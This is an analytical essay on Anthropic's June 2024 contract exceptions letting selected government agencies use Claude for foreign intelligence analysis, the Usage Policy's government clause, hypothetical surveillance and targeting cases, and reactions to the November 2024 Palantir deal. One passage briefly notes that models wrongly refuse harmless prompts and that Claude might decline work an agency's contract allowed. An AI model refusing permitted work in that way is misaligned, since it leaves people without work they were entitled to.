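# Anthropic's June 2024 exceptions to its usage policy for government agencies

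## What Anthropic's rules forbade in June 2024, and why intelligence work needed an exception

In June 2024 the AI company Anthropic announced that selected government agencies could use its Claude models for foreign intelligence analysis, which its general rules for customers forbade. It made these exceptions in individual contracts and said its other bans stayed in force. That November, Anthropic, the data company Palantir and Amazon Web Services offered Claude to US intelligence and defense agencies. Defenders and critics of the deal disputed the June announcement, both citing the same few sentences from it.

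Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Claude is its family of large language models, software that reads and writes text and so can translate documents, summarize them or answer questions about them. Anthropic's published Usage Policy lists what customers may and may not do with Claude. It was formerly called the Acceptable Use Policy, and both names are still in use.

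### Policy, contract and refusal

Anthropic's published policy, the terms of a contract, and refusals from the model can each limit how a customer uses Claude. The June 2024 exceptions were changes to contracts.

The usage policy binds business customers because their contracts require them to follow it. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), in force from May 1 of that year, customers could use Claude only in compliance with the policy. They had to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their use, and Anthropic could suspend them if it reasonably believed they were breaking the rules. Anthropic could update the policy and the terms by itself. Any other change to the terms had to be in writing and signed by both parties, so an agency on standard terms could not rely on an informal assurance that its work was acceptable. It needed a contractual exception,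 a term in its own contract that lifts or replaces a restriction for that customer only. Government buyers start from the same default. The terms Anthropic was using by July 2025 for sales through Carahsoft, a reseller to US agencies, also require compliance with the usage policy.

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the rules of 30 AI developers and drew similar distinctions. Developers often sign custom contracts with the companies that distribute their models, such as cloud providers, and Klyman found it unclear how much those contracts change the public rules. In its June announcement, Anthropic confirmed that some of its government contracts changed its public rules, but it did not publish the contracts.

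Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and some add a classifier, a second program that screens the model's output. These refusals and blocks match the written rules only loosely. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, which Klyman quotes, describes tests for harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses as violations. In the late 2026 version of its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic tells users that triggering an automatic block does not by itself mean they broke a rule. Claude could thus decline a task that an agency's contractual exception allowed, or give a customer with no exception an answer that the policy forbade. Anthropic did not mention retraining the model for agencies in its June announcement.

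### The bans that touched government work

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), then in force, took effect on June 6, 2024. Plushcap (2024), an index of company blogs, dates the announcement of the exceptions to June 26. The policy applied to anyone who used the company's products. It restricted how they could use them but did not bar governments, armies or intelligence services as customers. Many of the uses that mattered to such agencies came under a single heading on criminal justice, law enforcement, censorship and surveillance.

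Under that heading, customers could not use Claude to "target or track a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent". Anthropic gave facial recognition, battlefield management and predictive policing as examples. Battlefield management software tracks where forces are and helps commanders direct them. Predictive policing uses past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. The policy defines neither term, and battlefield management appears only as an example of tracking people without consent. A reader could take the ban to cover every system for directing troops, or only systems that follow individuals.

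The same heading barred customers from identifying content for a government to censor. It also ruled out deciding parole or sentencing, scoring people's trustworthiness, and using biometric data to infer someone's political opinions or religion.

Anthropic barred the use of Claude for police work at the local, state and national level, with two exceptions. Law enforcement organizations could use Claude in the back office, for internal training, call center support, document summarization and accounting. They could also use it to analyze data to locate missing persons, including in human trafficking cases, and for "other related applications", provided the work did not impair anyone's liberty, civil liberties or human rights. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 *Usage Policy Update* that these exceptions had sometimes made it difficult to tell what it permitted.

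Under other headings, the policy barred customers from using Claude to make, design or distribute weapons, or to gain unauthorized access to computer systems and networks. It made no exception for a state whose own laws allowed it to break into a foreign network. Customers also could not create and spread misleading information about a person, group or governing body, or invent fake personas to hide where content came from. An agency using Claude for covert influence operations would have violated that ban. The policy also forbade facilitating violence against individuals or groups and helping to disrupt power grids, water plants or air traffic control.

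Explicit rules on some of these subjects were uncommon in the industry. In data from April 2024, Klyman found that seven of the 30 policies expressly banned surveillance and seven did so for weapons. The version of Anthropic's policy then in force listed 69 kinds of prohibited use, the most among developers that keep their models' weights private. Cohere and OpenAI followed with 46 each. A rival could forbid as much with a few broad sentences, but specific bans make it easier to see when a customer's ordinary business breaks one.

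### An analyst with intercepted messages

Intelligence work mostly conflicted with the rules on consent and privacy. Suppose a US agency lawfully intercepts a month of messages between a foreign general and the general's staff. An analyst at the agency gives the messages to Claude and asks for a summary of whom the general spoke to, what they planned and where they meant to travel. The analyst is tracking the general's communications, and probably the general's location, without consent. The request also conflicts with a ban, under the policy's privacy heading, on collecting or gaining access to private or confidential information without permission.

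The agency's legal authority would not have made the request permissible. A lawful intercept might have complied with one of the privacy rules, which covered violations of privacy rights "as defined by applicable privacy laws". But the rules also banned tracking people without their consent, which the targets of foreign intelligence do not give. The analyst could not have relied on the permission for document summarization either, because it applied only to the back offices of law enforcement organizations.

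The argument that the analyst broke no rule has some force for a single stray message, since summarizing documents is among the most ordinary uses of Claude and other people did the intercepting with other equipment. It is much weaker for a month of one general's correspondence, because the purpose there is to follow the general's communications.

The general rules would have allowed plenty of other intelligence work, such as using Claude to translate foreign newspapers or compare published budgets. Agencies needed an exception because they also gather a great deal of material about particular people who don't know they are being watched.

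### The government clause

The policy's introduction already provided for such cases. A sentence there, the government clause, allows Anthropic to agree contracts with "certain governmental customers" that "tailor" its restrictions to the agency's public task and "legal authorities". Anthropic may do so if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract's restrictions and the "applicable safeguards" are "adequate to mitigate the potential harms addressed by this Usage Policy".

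The phrase "certain governmental customers" limits the clause to governments and lets Anthropic choose among them, so no agency has a right to an exception. The wording is not limited to the United States or to national bodies, so a city police force would qualify under it. It is less clear whether a private contractor that supplies Claude to an agency counts as a governmental customer.

"Tailoring" a restriction can mean loosening, replacing or tightening it. A contract could, for instance, keep the tracking ban for an agency's own citizens and drop it for foreign officials. The clause's wording also lets Anthropic tailor any restriction, including those on weapons and disinformation. Anthropic said in the June announcement that it had not changed those restrictions, but it could change them in a later contract without revising the policy.

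An agency's "legal authorities" are the statutes and orders that empower it to act, and those of a foreign intelligence service commonly allow it to collect foreigners' communications without their consent. The clause therefore takes legal authority into account, which the tracking ban did not. The words "in Anthropic's judgment" leave the decision to the company, and the clause requires no approval from a regulator or an outside board. This fits Klyman's finding that, across the industry, developers alone decide which uses are acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce their rules.

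Anthropic set itself a loose test. To "mitigate" a harm is to reduce it, not necessarily to prevent it. The policy does not define "safeguards", which could cover technical filters, audits or an agency's internal procedures. For the intercepted messages, the harm is surveillance of people who have not consented. A contract that permits the work cannot remove that harm, but it can limit whom the agency targets and what the agency does with the results. Anthropic then has to judge whether those limits are enough.

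The clause does not require Anthropic to release the contracts, summarize them, or reveal how many there are, so an outsider reading only the policy could learn that exceptions might exist but not which ones did. It also sets no date for reviewing the contracts. Anthropic's standard commercial terms add to the secrecy by requiring each party to protect information that the other identifies as confidential or that is plainly confidential.

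It is unclear when Anthropic added the clause. It is missing from Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect on September 15, 2023, but appears in the version with the effective date of June 6, 2024. Anthropic could have edited that version after its effective date, so it may have added the clause with the announcement of June 26. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, Anthropic's notice to customers about the rewrite, lists a restructured text, a new category of high-risk uses and new disclosure requirements, but does not mention government contracts. Anthropic may have thought the clause too minor for a summary of key changes, or it may not have written it yet. The clause was still in the policy, unchanged, in November 2026.

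The two versions differ in other ways that bear on government work:

| Subject | September 2023 version | June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people without consent | Forbidden | Forbidden, now including a person's emotional state |
| Battlefield management and predictive policing | Forbidden to businesses, as examples of covert surveillance | Forbidden to all users, as examples of tracking without consent |
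| Police work | Forbidden, except back-office tasks and missing-persons work by US forces | The same exceptions without the limit to US forces; internal training and trafficking cases added |
| Censorship for governments | No specific ban | Forbidden |
| Weapons | No designing, marketing, distributing or using | No producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing |
| Special contracts for governments | No mention | Possible, at Anthropic's discretion |

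Anthropic thus added some restrictions on government work in the same period that it gave itself the power to relax them. In 2023, its weapons rule covered the use of weapons. By June 2024 the rule's text no longer mentioned use, though the ban on facilitating violence covered some of the same conduct. Anthropic's announcement that month nevertheless said that its restrictions on the "design or use of weapons" remained.

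### Amazon's government services and AI Safety Levels

When Anthropic announced the exceptions, it also announced that it had made two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, available to agencies through two services of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. One was AWS GovCloud, which the November 2024 news report *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS* describes as Amazon's service for US government cloud workloads. The other was the AWS Marketplace for the US Intelligence Community, a catalog through which US intelligence agencies get outside vendors' software to run on Amazon's cloud.

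These services affect where the software runs and who can buy it, but not what the Usage Policy permits. A benefits office could run Claude on GovCloud to sort paperwork without an exception, while the analyst with the general's messages would have needed one on any cloud.

Anthropic also restricted the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. The levels come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2023, which matches safety and security measures to a model's dangerous capabilities. The scale borrows from the biosafety levels used for laboratories that handle pathogens. ASL-1 is for systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. An ASL-2 model shows early signs of dangerous capabilities. For example, it may give some instructions for building a biological weapon, but they are too unreliable to be of much use or add nothing to what a search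 engine would find. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on its own to a limited degree.

The models that Anthropic was selling in June 2024 were at ASL-2, so the condition excluded none of them. It would affect only later models, since any at a higher level would fall outside the exceptions until Anthropic extended them. The levels are also a poor guide to the harm that the tracking ban addressed. They are based on the catastrophes a model might help to cause, but a model at ASL-2 can summarize a month of someone's correspondence, and the danger to that person depends mainly on the agency reading it.

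## What the June 2024 announcement allowed and what it kept forbidden

Anthropic published the announcement, "Expanding access to Claude for government", on June 26, 2024. A forum post, *Claude goes to War?* (2024), quoted the passage on the exceptions at 19:12 that day. The quotation matches the text still on Anthropic's website, so later disputes about the passage concern the original wording.

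Most of the announcement was about ordinary office work. Anthropic suggested that agencies use Claude to improve services for citizens, review documents, inform policy with data and write realistic training scenarios. Little of this needed an exception. Anthropic offered two models through Amazon, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, neither of which was its newest. In the same post it mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had examined before its release. Anthropic mentioned no other outside scrutiny of its models, and none of how agencies used them.

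In June 2024, Anthropic announced that it was adapting its service agreements to governments' needs, missions and legal authorities. As an example, it gave "a set of contractual exceptions" that allowed "carefully selected government agencies" to use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis". All other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship, and malicious cyber operations.

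Foreign intelligence analysis usually means interpreting information about foreign states, groups or persons for a government. Collecting the information, for instance by tapping a phone, is a separate activity, and so is acting on it. Anthropic did not define the term but gave three examples:

- **Combating human trafficking.** The general policy already let police analyze data to find missing persons in trafficking cases. Under the exception, an intelligence agency could also study the traffickers, such as who pays whom and which routes they use. "Combating" is an aim rather than a kind of analysis, though, and arresting traffickers or freezing their accounts would go beyond analysis.
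- **Identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns.** An analyst might have Claude compare thousands of social media posts for signs that one foreign service wrote them.
- **Warning of potential military activities.** Anthropic said that this could open "a window for diplomacy to prevent or deter them".

Anthropic introduced the three examples with "such as", so the permission isn't limited to them. All three are protective, and few people would object to them, but working out a foreign minister's negotiating position before trade talks is also foreign intelligence analysis, and nothing in the announcement rules that out.

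Anthropic did not name any agency that had received an exception. It also did not limit the exceptions to the United States, although one of the two Amazon services was for US intelligence agencies. It wrote of helping "elected governments", which suggests a preference for democracies but does not make election a condition. In a 2026 statement, Anthropic said it had supported "American warfighters since June 2024". The armed forces may therefore have been among the first users, but the announcement mentioned military activity only as something to give warning of.

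Anthropic limited the exceptions to ASL-2 models "at present", and did not say how it would decide whether to extend them to more dangerous ones. It also promised to evaluate its partnerships and their impacts regularly, but gave no timetable or criteria, did not promise to publish the results, and did not say what it would do if an evaluation found problems.

### The exceptions page

Anthropic restated the arrangement in a short support article, "Exceptions to our Usage Policy". Press coverage and online discussion of the Palantir deal in November 2024 quoted the article's main passage, and this account relies on those quotations. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, an index of help articles, lists the article by title.

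On this page, Anthropic says it "may allow" carefully selected government entities to carry out foreign intelligence analysis "in accordance with applicable law". In the announcement, it had said that the exceptions existed and what they allowed. "May allow" leaves the decision to Anthropic, so an agency could not cite the page as permission and would have to check its own contract.

The page also adds domestic surveillance, which the announcement did not mention, to the restrictions that remain. This probably changed nothing in substance, because the general policy bans tracking anyone without consent, at home or abroad, and an exception for foreign intelligence would leave the domestic part of that ban in place. But the addition gave critics and defenders a specific promise to cite.

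The page gives more detail than the announcement about how Anthropic chooses agencies. Anthropic tailors its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal authorities, and the factors it considers include "the extent of the agency's willingness to engage in ongoing dialogue". Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs and a former cybersecurity official at the White House's National Security Council, gave a fuller account that November in FedScoop's *Anthropic eyes FedRAMP accreditation in quest to sell more AI to government*. He said Anthropic made exceptions case by case for certain national security agencies. It considered whether its models suited the task and whether there were enough protections to keep the work within the agency's legal authority and free of undue risk. He said it also looked for democratic oversight of the agency, such as inspectors general (internal watchdogs),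 Congress, and internal systems that monitor users' activity.

These are sensible things to ask about, but the government is responsible for most of the checking. Anthropic tells ordinary customers in its Usage Policy that its Trust and Safety team will use detection and monitoring to enforce the rules. In the announcement, Anthropic did not say whether the team could do this for an intelligence agency. Dialogue with the agency is a weaker substitute for monitoring, because Anthropic learns only what the agency chooses to tell it. The promised evaluations have the same weakness if Anthropic cannot see how the agency uses the model.

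Sellitto's list of remaining bans also differs from the other two:

| Subject | June announcement | Exceptions page | Sellitto in FedScoop, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Disinformation campaigns | Disinformation campaigns | "Information operations" |
| Weapons and force | Design or use of weapons | Design or use of weapons | "Targeting to inflict harm" |
| Censorship | Named | Named | Named |
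| Domestic surveillance | Not named | Named | Named |
| Malicious cyber operations | Named | Named | Not named |

None of the three lists is presented as complete, so a ban's absence from one does not mean Anthropic had dropped it. The differences in wording matter more, because an information operation can consist entirely of true statements, unlike disinformation, which is false by definition. Similarly, an officer can select a target without designing or firing a weapon.

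### What the wording leaves open

Both texts use "for example", but they apply it to different things. The announcement presents the whole set of exceptions as an example of how Anthropic was adapting its service agreements. The other adaptations could be further exceptions or routine changes to payment or liability terms. The exceptions page gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what Anthropic may allow, which more clearly implies that it could allow other things. The page is therefore firmer than the announcement on domestic surveillance but more open about how many kinds of exception there might be.

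The next sentence, that all other restrictions remain, most naturally describes the contracts that permit intelligence analysis. A separate contract with another agency could therefore lift a different restriction without making the sentence false, and the government clause in the general policy would permit such a contract. None of this is evidence that one existed, and a reader in June 2024 could fairly have taken the announcement as a full account of what Anthropic had agreed to by then.

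It is also unclear which restrictions the "other" ones are, because Anthropic described the work it was permitting but not the clauses it was lifting. The work plainly conflicts with the ban on tracking people without consent, but the same clause also lists battlefield management as an example of what it forbids. Only someone who had read the contract could tell whether that explicit ban still applied, since the contract could have lifted the whole clause or lifted it only for intelligence analysis.

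"Legally authorized" makes the government's own law part of the test. The phrase excludes rogue operations and is slightly stricter than "in accordance with applicable law", since an agency needs a source of authority and not merely the absence of a prohibition. But US law prohibits little surveillance abroad. *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten about a later Pentagon contract standard, explains that the US may legally conduct both mass and targeted surveillance of foreigners in their own countries. US presidents claim an inherent constitutional power to authorize foreign intelligence surveillance, and courts have generally refused to hear the cases that would test this claim. The essay adds that the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, can change many of the relevant rules whenever it likes. An exception tied to legal authority could therefore come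 to allow more without any change to the contract, unless the contract specified the law as it stood at signing.

In its 2026 statement on the Department of War, Anthropic argued that where mass domestic surveillance is legal, this is only because the law has not caught up with AI. It supported lawful foreign intelligence work in the same statement. Anthropic seems to have accepted legality as a test for surveillance of foreigners but not of Americans.

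The announcement presents the ban on the "use of weapons" as an existing rule, but the weapons clause in the Usage Policy no longer mentioned use. Anthropic may have been summarizing loosely, with the 2023 wording or the ban on facilitating violence in mind, or the government contracts may have had their own weapons clause. Either way, Anthropic told the public that the ban covered use, and would have found it hard to argue otherwise later.

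### Four test cases

The simplest case is warning of a troop build-up, which is one of Anthropic's own examples. A selected agency with the legal authority may, for instance, give Claude intercepted messages, rail timetables and local news reports and ask whether a neighboring army is preparing to invade. The phrase about diplomacy explains why Anthropic thought this use beneficial. It probably does not require the agency to send diplomats rather than reinforcements, because Anthropic also wrote of deterring military action, which governments often do by moving troops.

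The permission is less certain once fighting starts. An analyst who asks Claude every hour where each enemy brigade has gone is no longer warning of potential activity, and is close to battlefield management. The general policy would not require anyone to check Claude's answers before or after fighting starts. It requires review by a qualified professional for certain uses in fields such as law, medicine and insurance, but not for intelligence. A false warning of invasion could do far more damage than a bad insurance decision, so an agency's own review procedures matter a good deal.

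Suppose the agency finds a foreign influence campaign and wants Claude to draft posts against it, to publish under the names of invented local citizens. The exception covers finding the campaign, but drafting posts is not analysis, so the general rules apply to it. The ban on disinformation forbids false posts. The agency has a better argument if the posts are true, because the rule against fake personas forbids misleading people about the origin of content "without consent or legal right", and a government lawyer could say that a statute on covert action supplies the legal right.

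That argument probably fails. The general policy separately forbids using Claude to promote a political issue or position, whether or not the content is true, and most counter-propaganda does that. Sellitto's statement that Anthropic still restricted "information operations" also suggests a ban that covers true content as well as false. So the announcement, read with the general policy, forbids nearly all covert counter-propaganda. An agency could still use Claude to write an internal report on the foreign campaign, and its press office could draw on that report for a public rebuttal under the agency's own name.

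Using the same analysis to pick strike targets is a much harder case, but on the best reading, Anthropic forbade it. Suppose Claude's report on the troop build-up identifies a headquarters and two fuel depots, and officers then ask Claude which to bomb first. Ranking sites for attack helps someone use weapons, and the general policy forbids facilitating violence against people or property, and even using Claude to interfere with the operation of military bases. The agency might call the request intelligence work, since armed forces commonly involve their intelligence staff in choosing targets, but Sellitto's phrase "targeting to inflict harm" describes it almost exactly.

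However, the officers may not need to ask Claude, because they could take the report it wrote for a permitted purpose and choose the targets themselves. Anthropic did not say whether its restrictions still apply to a report once the analyst has passed it on. The ban on facilitating violence could be read to cover this use, but that reading would also forbid a warning of invasion that helps a defending army aim its guns. Anthropic clearly meant to permit such warnings, so the ban must be narrower than that, but Anthropic did not specify its limits in the announcement.

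Scientific American later raised this problem about Claude's use in Palantir's systems. In its article, Peter Asaro, who studies autonomous weapons, cited Lavender and Gospel, Israeli military systems that reportedly use AI to produce huge lists of targets for a human operator to approve, so that software does most of the selecting. Claude could have a similar role if it sorts intelligence and picks out persons of interest, and Anthropic might be unable to say where the analysis ends and the targeting begins. A rule that separates the two is easy to apply when different people do each job with different tools, but much harder when one program does both.

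The last case again involves the foreign general whose messages a US agency has intercepted, some of them from an American businessman in Ohio. The agency asks Claude to summarize the month's correspondence, and the summary includes what the businessman wrote. The general is the target and the purpose is foreign intelligence, so the exception appears to cover the summary if the law allows the agency to analyze the whole collection. A rule that excluded every message from an American would make the exception almost useless for communications, since foreign officials often write to Americans.

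Suppose the analyst then searches the collection for the businessman's name, to learn about him rather than the general. The messages are the same and the agency may have collected them lawfully, but the search looks like domestic surveillance, which remains forbidden under the exceptions page. Anthropic did not define the term. Whether surveillance is domestic could depend on where a person is, their citizenship, whom the agency first targeted, or whom the analyst is asking about. These tests give different results for the businessman, and for an American living in Paris or a French student in Ohio. Anthropic's 2026 statement does not help much, because it concerns "mass" domestic surveillance and this is a search for one person. If the contracts don't define the term either, the agency's lawyers would in practice decide what counts as domestic.

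## How the exceptions were read when the Palantir deal was announced

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models through Palantir's AI Platform, which lets organizations run language models on their own data. Amazon Web Services supplied the cloud. Palantir had added Claude to the platform earlier that month. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said Palantir was the first industry partner to bring Claude into classified environments.

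The platform ran in an environment with the Defense Department's Impact Level 6 accreditation, which covers data classified up to "secret", one level below "top secret". Intelligence services often classify raw intercepts above "secret", so the analyst with the foreign general's messages may have had to work outside the platform.

The companies' November press release listed uses such as processing large amounts of data, identifying patterns and trends, streamlining document review, and helping officials decide in "time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". Anthropic's June announcement, *Expanding access to Claude for government*, describes document review in almost the same words and presents it as ordinary office work. The November list is hard to compare with the exceptions because it describes techniques, not purposes. An agency that looks for patterns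 in data might be forecasting demand for spare parts, which the general rules allowed, or following a person's movements, which needed an exception. It might also be picking targets, which Anthropic had probably forbidden to everyone.

The companies did not mention the Usage Policy, the exceptions or the remaining bans in the release. Kate Earle Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales and partnerships, said Claude would "dramatically improve intelligence analysis", which fits what Anthropic had allowed in June. Sankar promised "decision advantage" for the agencies' "most critical missions" and an "asymmetric AI advantage" for the US government and its allies. He did not mention carefully selecting agencies or opening a window for diplomacy, both of which Anthropic had written about in June.

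The offer to "defense agencies" does not by itself go beyond the June announcement. The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Defense Department, so a defense agency could do the foreign intelligence analysis that Anthropic had described. Other defense agencies could use Claude for anything the general rules allowed. But neither company explained in the release how Anthropic selected agencies that got Claude from Palantir, a private contractor. Anthropic could have signed a contract with each agency or required Palantir to pass its terms on.

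### Paraphrases in the press

Some reporters left the exceptions out. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) covered the deal as a procurement story, in which companies that already held security accreditations had an advantage. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) described how Anthropic trains Claude to give less harmful answers, but not the rules on what an agency could ask for.

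TechCrunch's *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS* reported that Anthropic's terms of service allowed tasks like legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, identifying covert influence campaigns and warning of military activities. These tasks come from the June announcement, but the exceptions did not apply to every customer, as general terms of service do. The article also listed the three tasks as separate items. In the announcement, identifying influence campaigns and warning of military activities are examples of legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, so an agency needs legal authority for them too.

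TechCrunch also misstated the limits, combining a condition on the model with conditions on the customer. It reported that the terms did not apply to AI systems that raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could be used for disinformation, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance or malicious cyber operations. Anthropic had limited the exceptions to ASL-2 models and had separately kept its bans on certain uses by customers. Taken literally, TechCrunch's version would have excluded Claude, since any model that writes fluent prose can be used for disinformation.

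Futurism, citing TechCrunch, wrote that since June the terms "conveniently carve out contractual exceptions for military and intelligence use". The exceptions were contractual, but "military use" is much broader than giving warning of military activity, which is what Anthropic had announced. The phrase is defensible if it means that a military intelligence unit could have an exception. Most readers probably thought of combat, though, and Futurism did not tell them that the bans on weapons and disinformation remained. It also quoted the companies' line about time-sensitive decisions but left out the words that followed, about preserving officials' authority.

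Futurism's stronger points were about matters Anthropic had not addressed in June. Chatbots make up facts, and none of the conditions in the June announcement concerned accuracy. Palantir had also won a $480 million US Army contract earlier in 2024 to build out the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to identify targets. Anthropic banned the use of Claude for weapons but had not explained how it would keep Claude's analysis out of Palantir's targeting system.

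Much of the criticism was about Anthropic's reputation. Futurism said the alliance was at odds with the company's claim to put "safety at the frontier", and Ars Technica reported criticism from others, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. The exact terms matter less to this complaint, because a company can follow all its published rules and still disappoint people who expected it to stay out of defense work.

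### Meta's Llama and the question of a policy change

Shortly before the Palantir deal, Meta opened its Llama models to US national security users, and several outlets reported the two events together. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic and Meta had "changed their stances on military and intelligence applications". The notes to *#189*, an episode of an AI news podcast, call the Palantir deal "a significant policy shift" for Anthropic.

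Anthropic changed its rules in June, more than four months before the deal. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* mentions an earlier change but dates it to July. It correctly notes that Anthropic still prohibited developing weapons and mounting cyberattacks. It is less accurate in counting Anthropic among the developers that had forbidden military applications, because Anthropic's general policy prohibited particular activities but did not bar armed forces as customers.

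In November, Claude's potential reach grew because a large defense contractor was now selling it to a whole class of agencies for use on secret data. People who judged Anthropic by its rules could fairly say that nothing had changed since June, but its business gave others good reason to see a large step. The June announcement had emphasized office work, which gave readers little warning of that step.

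The comparison with Meta also hides a difference in what the two companies allowed. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* lists several uses that Meta's partners had in mind for Llama. The last two in the table are for Defense Llama, a version that the contractor Scale AI adapted for national security work. Under the June announcement and the general policy, Anthropic would have treated the same uses of Claude quite differently from one another:

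| Planned use of Llama | The same use of Claude |
|---|---|
| Logistics | Allowed without an exception |
| Cybersecurity | Allowed for defense; malicious operations forbidden |
| Intelligence analysis | Allowed for selected agencies, if foreign and legally authorized |
| Tracking terrorists' finances | Allowed on the same conditions; probably forbidden to police forces |
| Analyzing an adversary's vulnerabilities | Probably allowed as a warning or assessment; forbidden as a way to choose targets |
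| Planning military operations | Probably forbidden, at least where it means directing forces or choosing targets |

Meta also publishes Llama's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so Scale AI could retrain the model itself. Anthropic keeps Claude's weights private, so Palantir depended on Anthropic for new versions. This gave Anthropic some leverage over customers if it learned they had broken its terms.

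### Hubinger's defense and the case for engagement

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, defended the deal in *evhub's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Hubinger had shown the post to Anthropic first but presented the views as personal, and wrote that the company had been very open with its staff about the partnership. The main argument was that anyone who takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously has to engage with the US government, because shutting it out of AI is not a viable strategy. Hubinger wrote that some lines would need careful thought before anyone crossed them, but that intelligence analysis seemed "definitely fine".

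Hubinger also cited an article by the journalist Ezra Klein on "everything-bagel liberalism", the habit of loading a project with so many worthy goals that it fails at its main one. Hubinger worried that AI safety could fail in the same way if a company had to rule out every possible misuse by a government as well as prevent catastrophe.

This defense depends little on the June announcement. Anthropic's remaining bans mostly covered misuse by governments, which Hubinger treated as a distraction from catastrophic risk. A reader who accepted his argument would have reason to support the deal even if the limits were somewhat looser, and no strong reason to ask how Anthropic enforced them.

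Some replies questioned whether the government would have got AI anyway. Tao Lin thought the deal was probably good but disagreed that keeping the government out was impossible, since bureaucracy blocks many military projects and older contractors with exclusive deals might delay military AI by two years or more. Another commenter expected the NSA to build its own language models on its own chips if companies refused to supply them. Someone else replied that this would arguably be better, because the NSA would not sell its models to countries like Saudi Arabia and could stop its staff from taking their knowledge elsewhere. The same person also argued that engineers in San Francisco tend to regard NSA work as morally grey, and that Anthropic would be telling them it was acceptable.

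A self-described frequent critic of Anthropic agreed with Hubinger on the basic points and doubted that the main risks from AI came through military technology or intelligence analysis. The critic worried that defense work might cloud the company's thinking and make it harder for the government and the public to hold it accountable. Someone replied that models trained to kill people are, all else equal, more likely to cause problems of that kind. That may be a good objection to some military AI, but Anthropic had announced different contracts for agencies and had not mentioned different training. The objection applies better to a model like Defense Llama, which Scale AI retrained for national security work.

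Stephen Fowler found Hubinger's position "overly convenient" for someone whose job might depend on it, and asked what future event would change Hubinger's mind. His hypothetical example was a pro-American despot who tortures to death tens of thousands of union activists and their families, using a list of sympathizers that the US compiled by running social media and mobile phone data through Claude. Ben Pace, another commenter, thought any public discussion of criticism by Anthropic's staff was useful and did not want to discourage it by demanding more work from them. Fowler accepted that Hubinger might have to clear any reply with the company.

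Fowler's example is a hard case for the exceptions because the activists are foreigners, US law might well allow the surveillance, and compiling the list is a kind of analysis. The ban on facilitating violence or intimidation would apply if the agency knew what its ally intended, but an agency that did not know, or chose not to ask, could say that it had only done intelligence work. Anthropic had not said in June whether an agency could share Claude's output with another government, or what would make Anthropic end a partnership. Fowler found the second omission in Hubinger's post as well.

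### What the June terms could settle

One commenter in evhub's thread pointed out that the November announcement did not limit the deal to intelligence analysis. The commenter wrote that US agencies run misinformation campaigns, such as one against vaccines in the Philippines, and that the public had no sign that anything would stop them from using Claude for the next one. The commenter added that if Anthropic had obtained promises, it should publish them and explain how it enforced them.

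The commenter had read the press release correctly. But a second Anthropic employee replied that they had checked internally and that the partnership was "still subject to the same terms" as the June announcement. The employee quoted the passage on the exceptions and the corresponding passage from the exceptions page, both already public. If the employee was right, an agency that used Claude to write false posts about vaccines would be breaking its terms. The June announcement therefore counters the charge that the deal allowed disinformation, and the similar charge about weapons.

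The employee did not say whether they had read the contracts or asked a colleague, and a critic guessed that very few people at Anthropic had seen the contracts, so it is unclear how much the reply proves. The reply is still better evidence than the press release because it concerns this particular deal and the employee disclosed their conflict of interest.

The same critic called the passage from the exceptions page a carefully worded non-denial. The critic argued that because the passage begins with "for example", Anthropic could also grant an exception for a disinformation campaign. That is a fair reading of the page but a weaker objection to the Palantir deal, because the employee had said the partnership was under the June terms, which keep the ban on disinformation. The objection would apply to the deal only if the employee was mistaken or an agency using Palantir had a separate exception.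 Both are possible, but the critic offered no evidence of either.

Another objection was that US agencies have broken such limits before. Commenters cited Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks, which revealed how widely the NSA had been collecting Americans' communications, and the disinformation campaigns that US agencies had run on Facebook against its rules. The Facebook case is the weaker parallel in that people who open fake accounts have not negotiated a contract with the site. It is also more worrying, because Facebook could at least look for the accounts on its own servers.

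The Snowden case bears more directly on Anthropic's safeguards because the NSA was already subject to oversight by inspectors general and Congress, which Sellitto said Anthropic looked for, when it ran the programs that Snowden exposed. Such oversight may catch an analyst who searches for a neighbor's name, but it is a poor defense against a program that an agency's own lawyers have approved.

Critics also argued that Anthropic could not check how agencies used Claude on classified systems, and that without checks a contract would not restrain an agency determined to break it. One critic proposed letting a few Anthropic employees inspect how agencies used it. That would be an improvement on "ongoing dialogue", though the employees would need security clearances and could not publish what they found. Neither the June announcement nor the November release shows that Anthropic had arranged such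 access. The bans still had some force without it, because government lawyers read contracts and many officials follow them, but Anthropic could not have told the public with confidence that agencies were complying.

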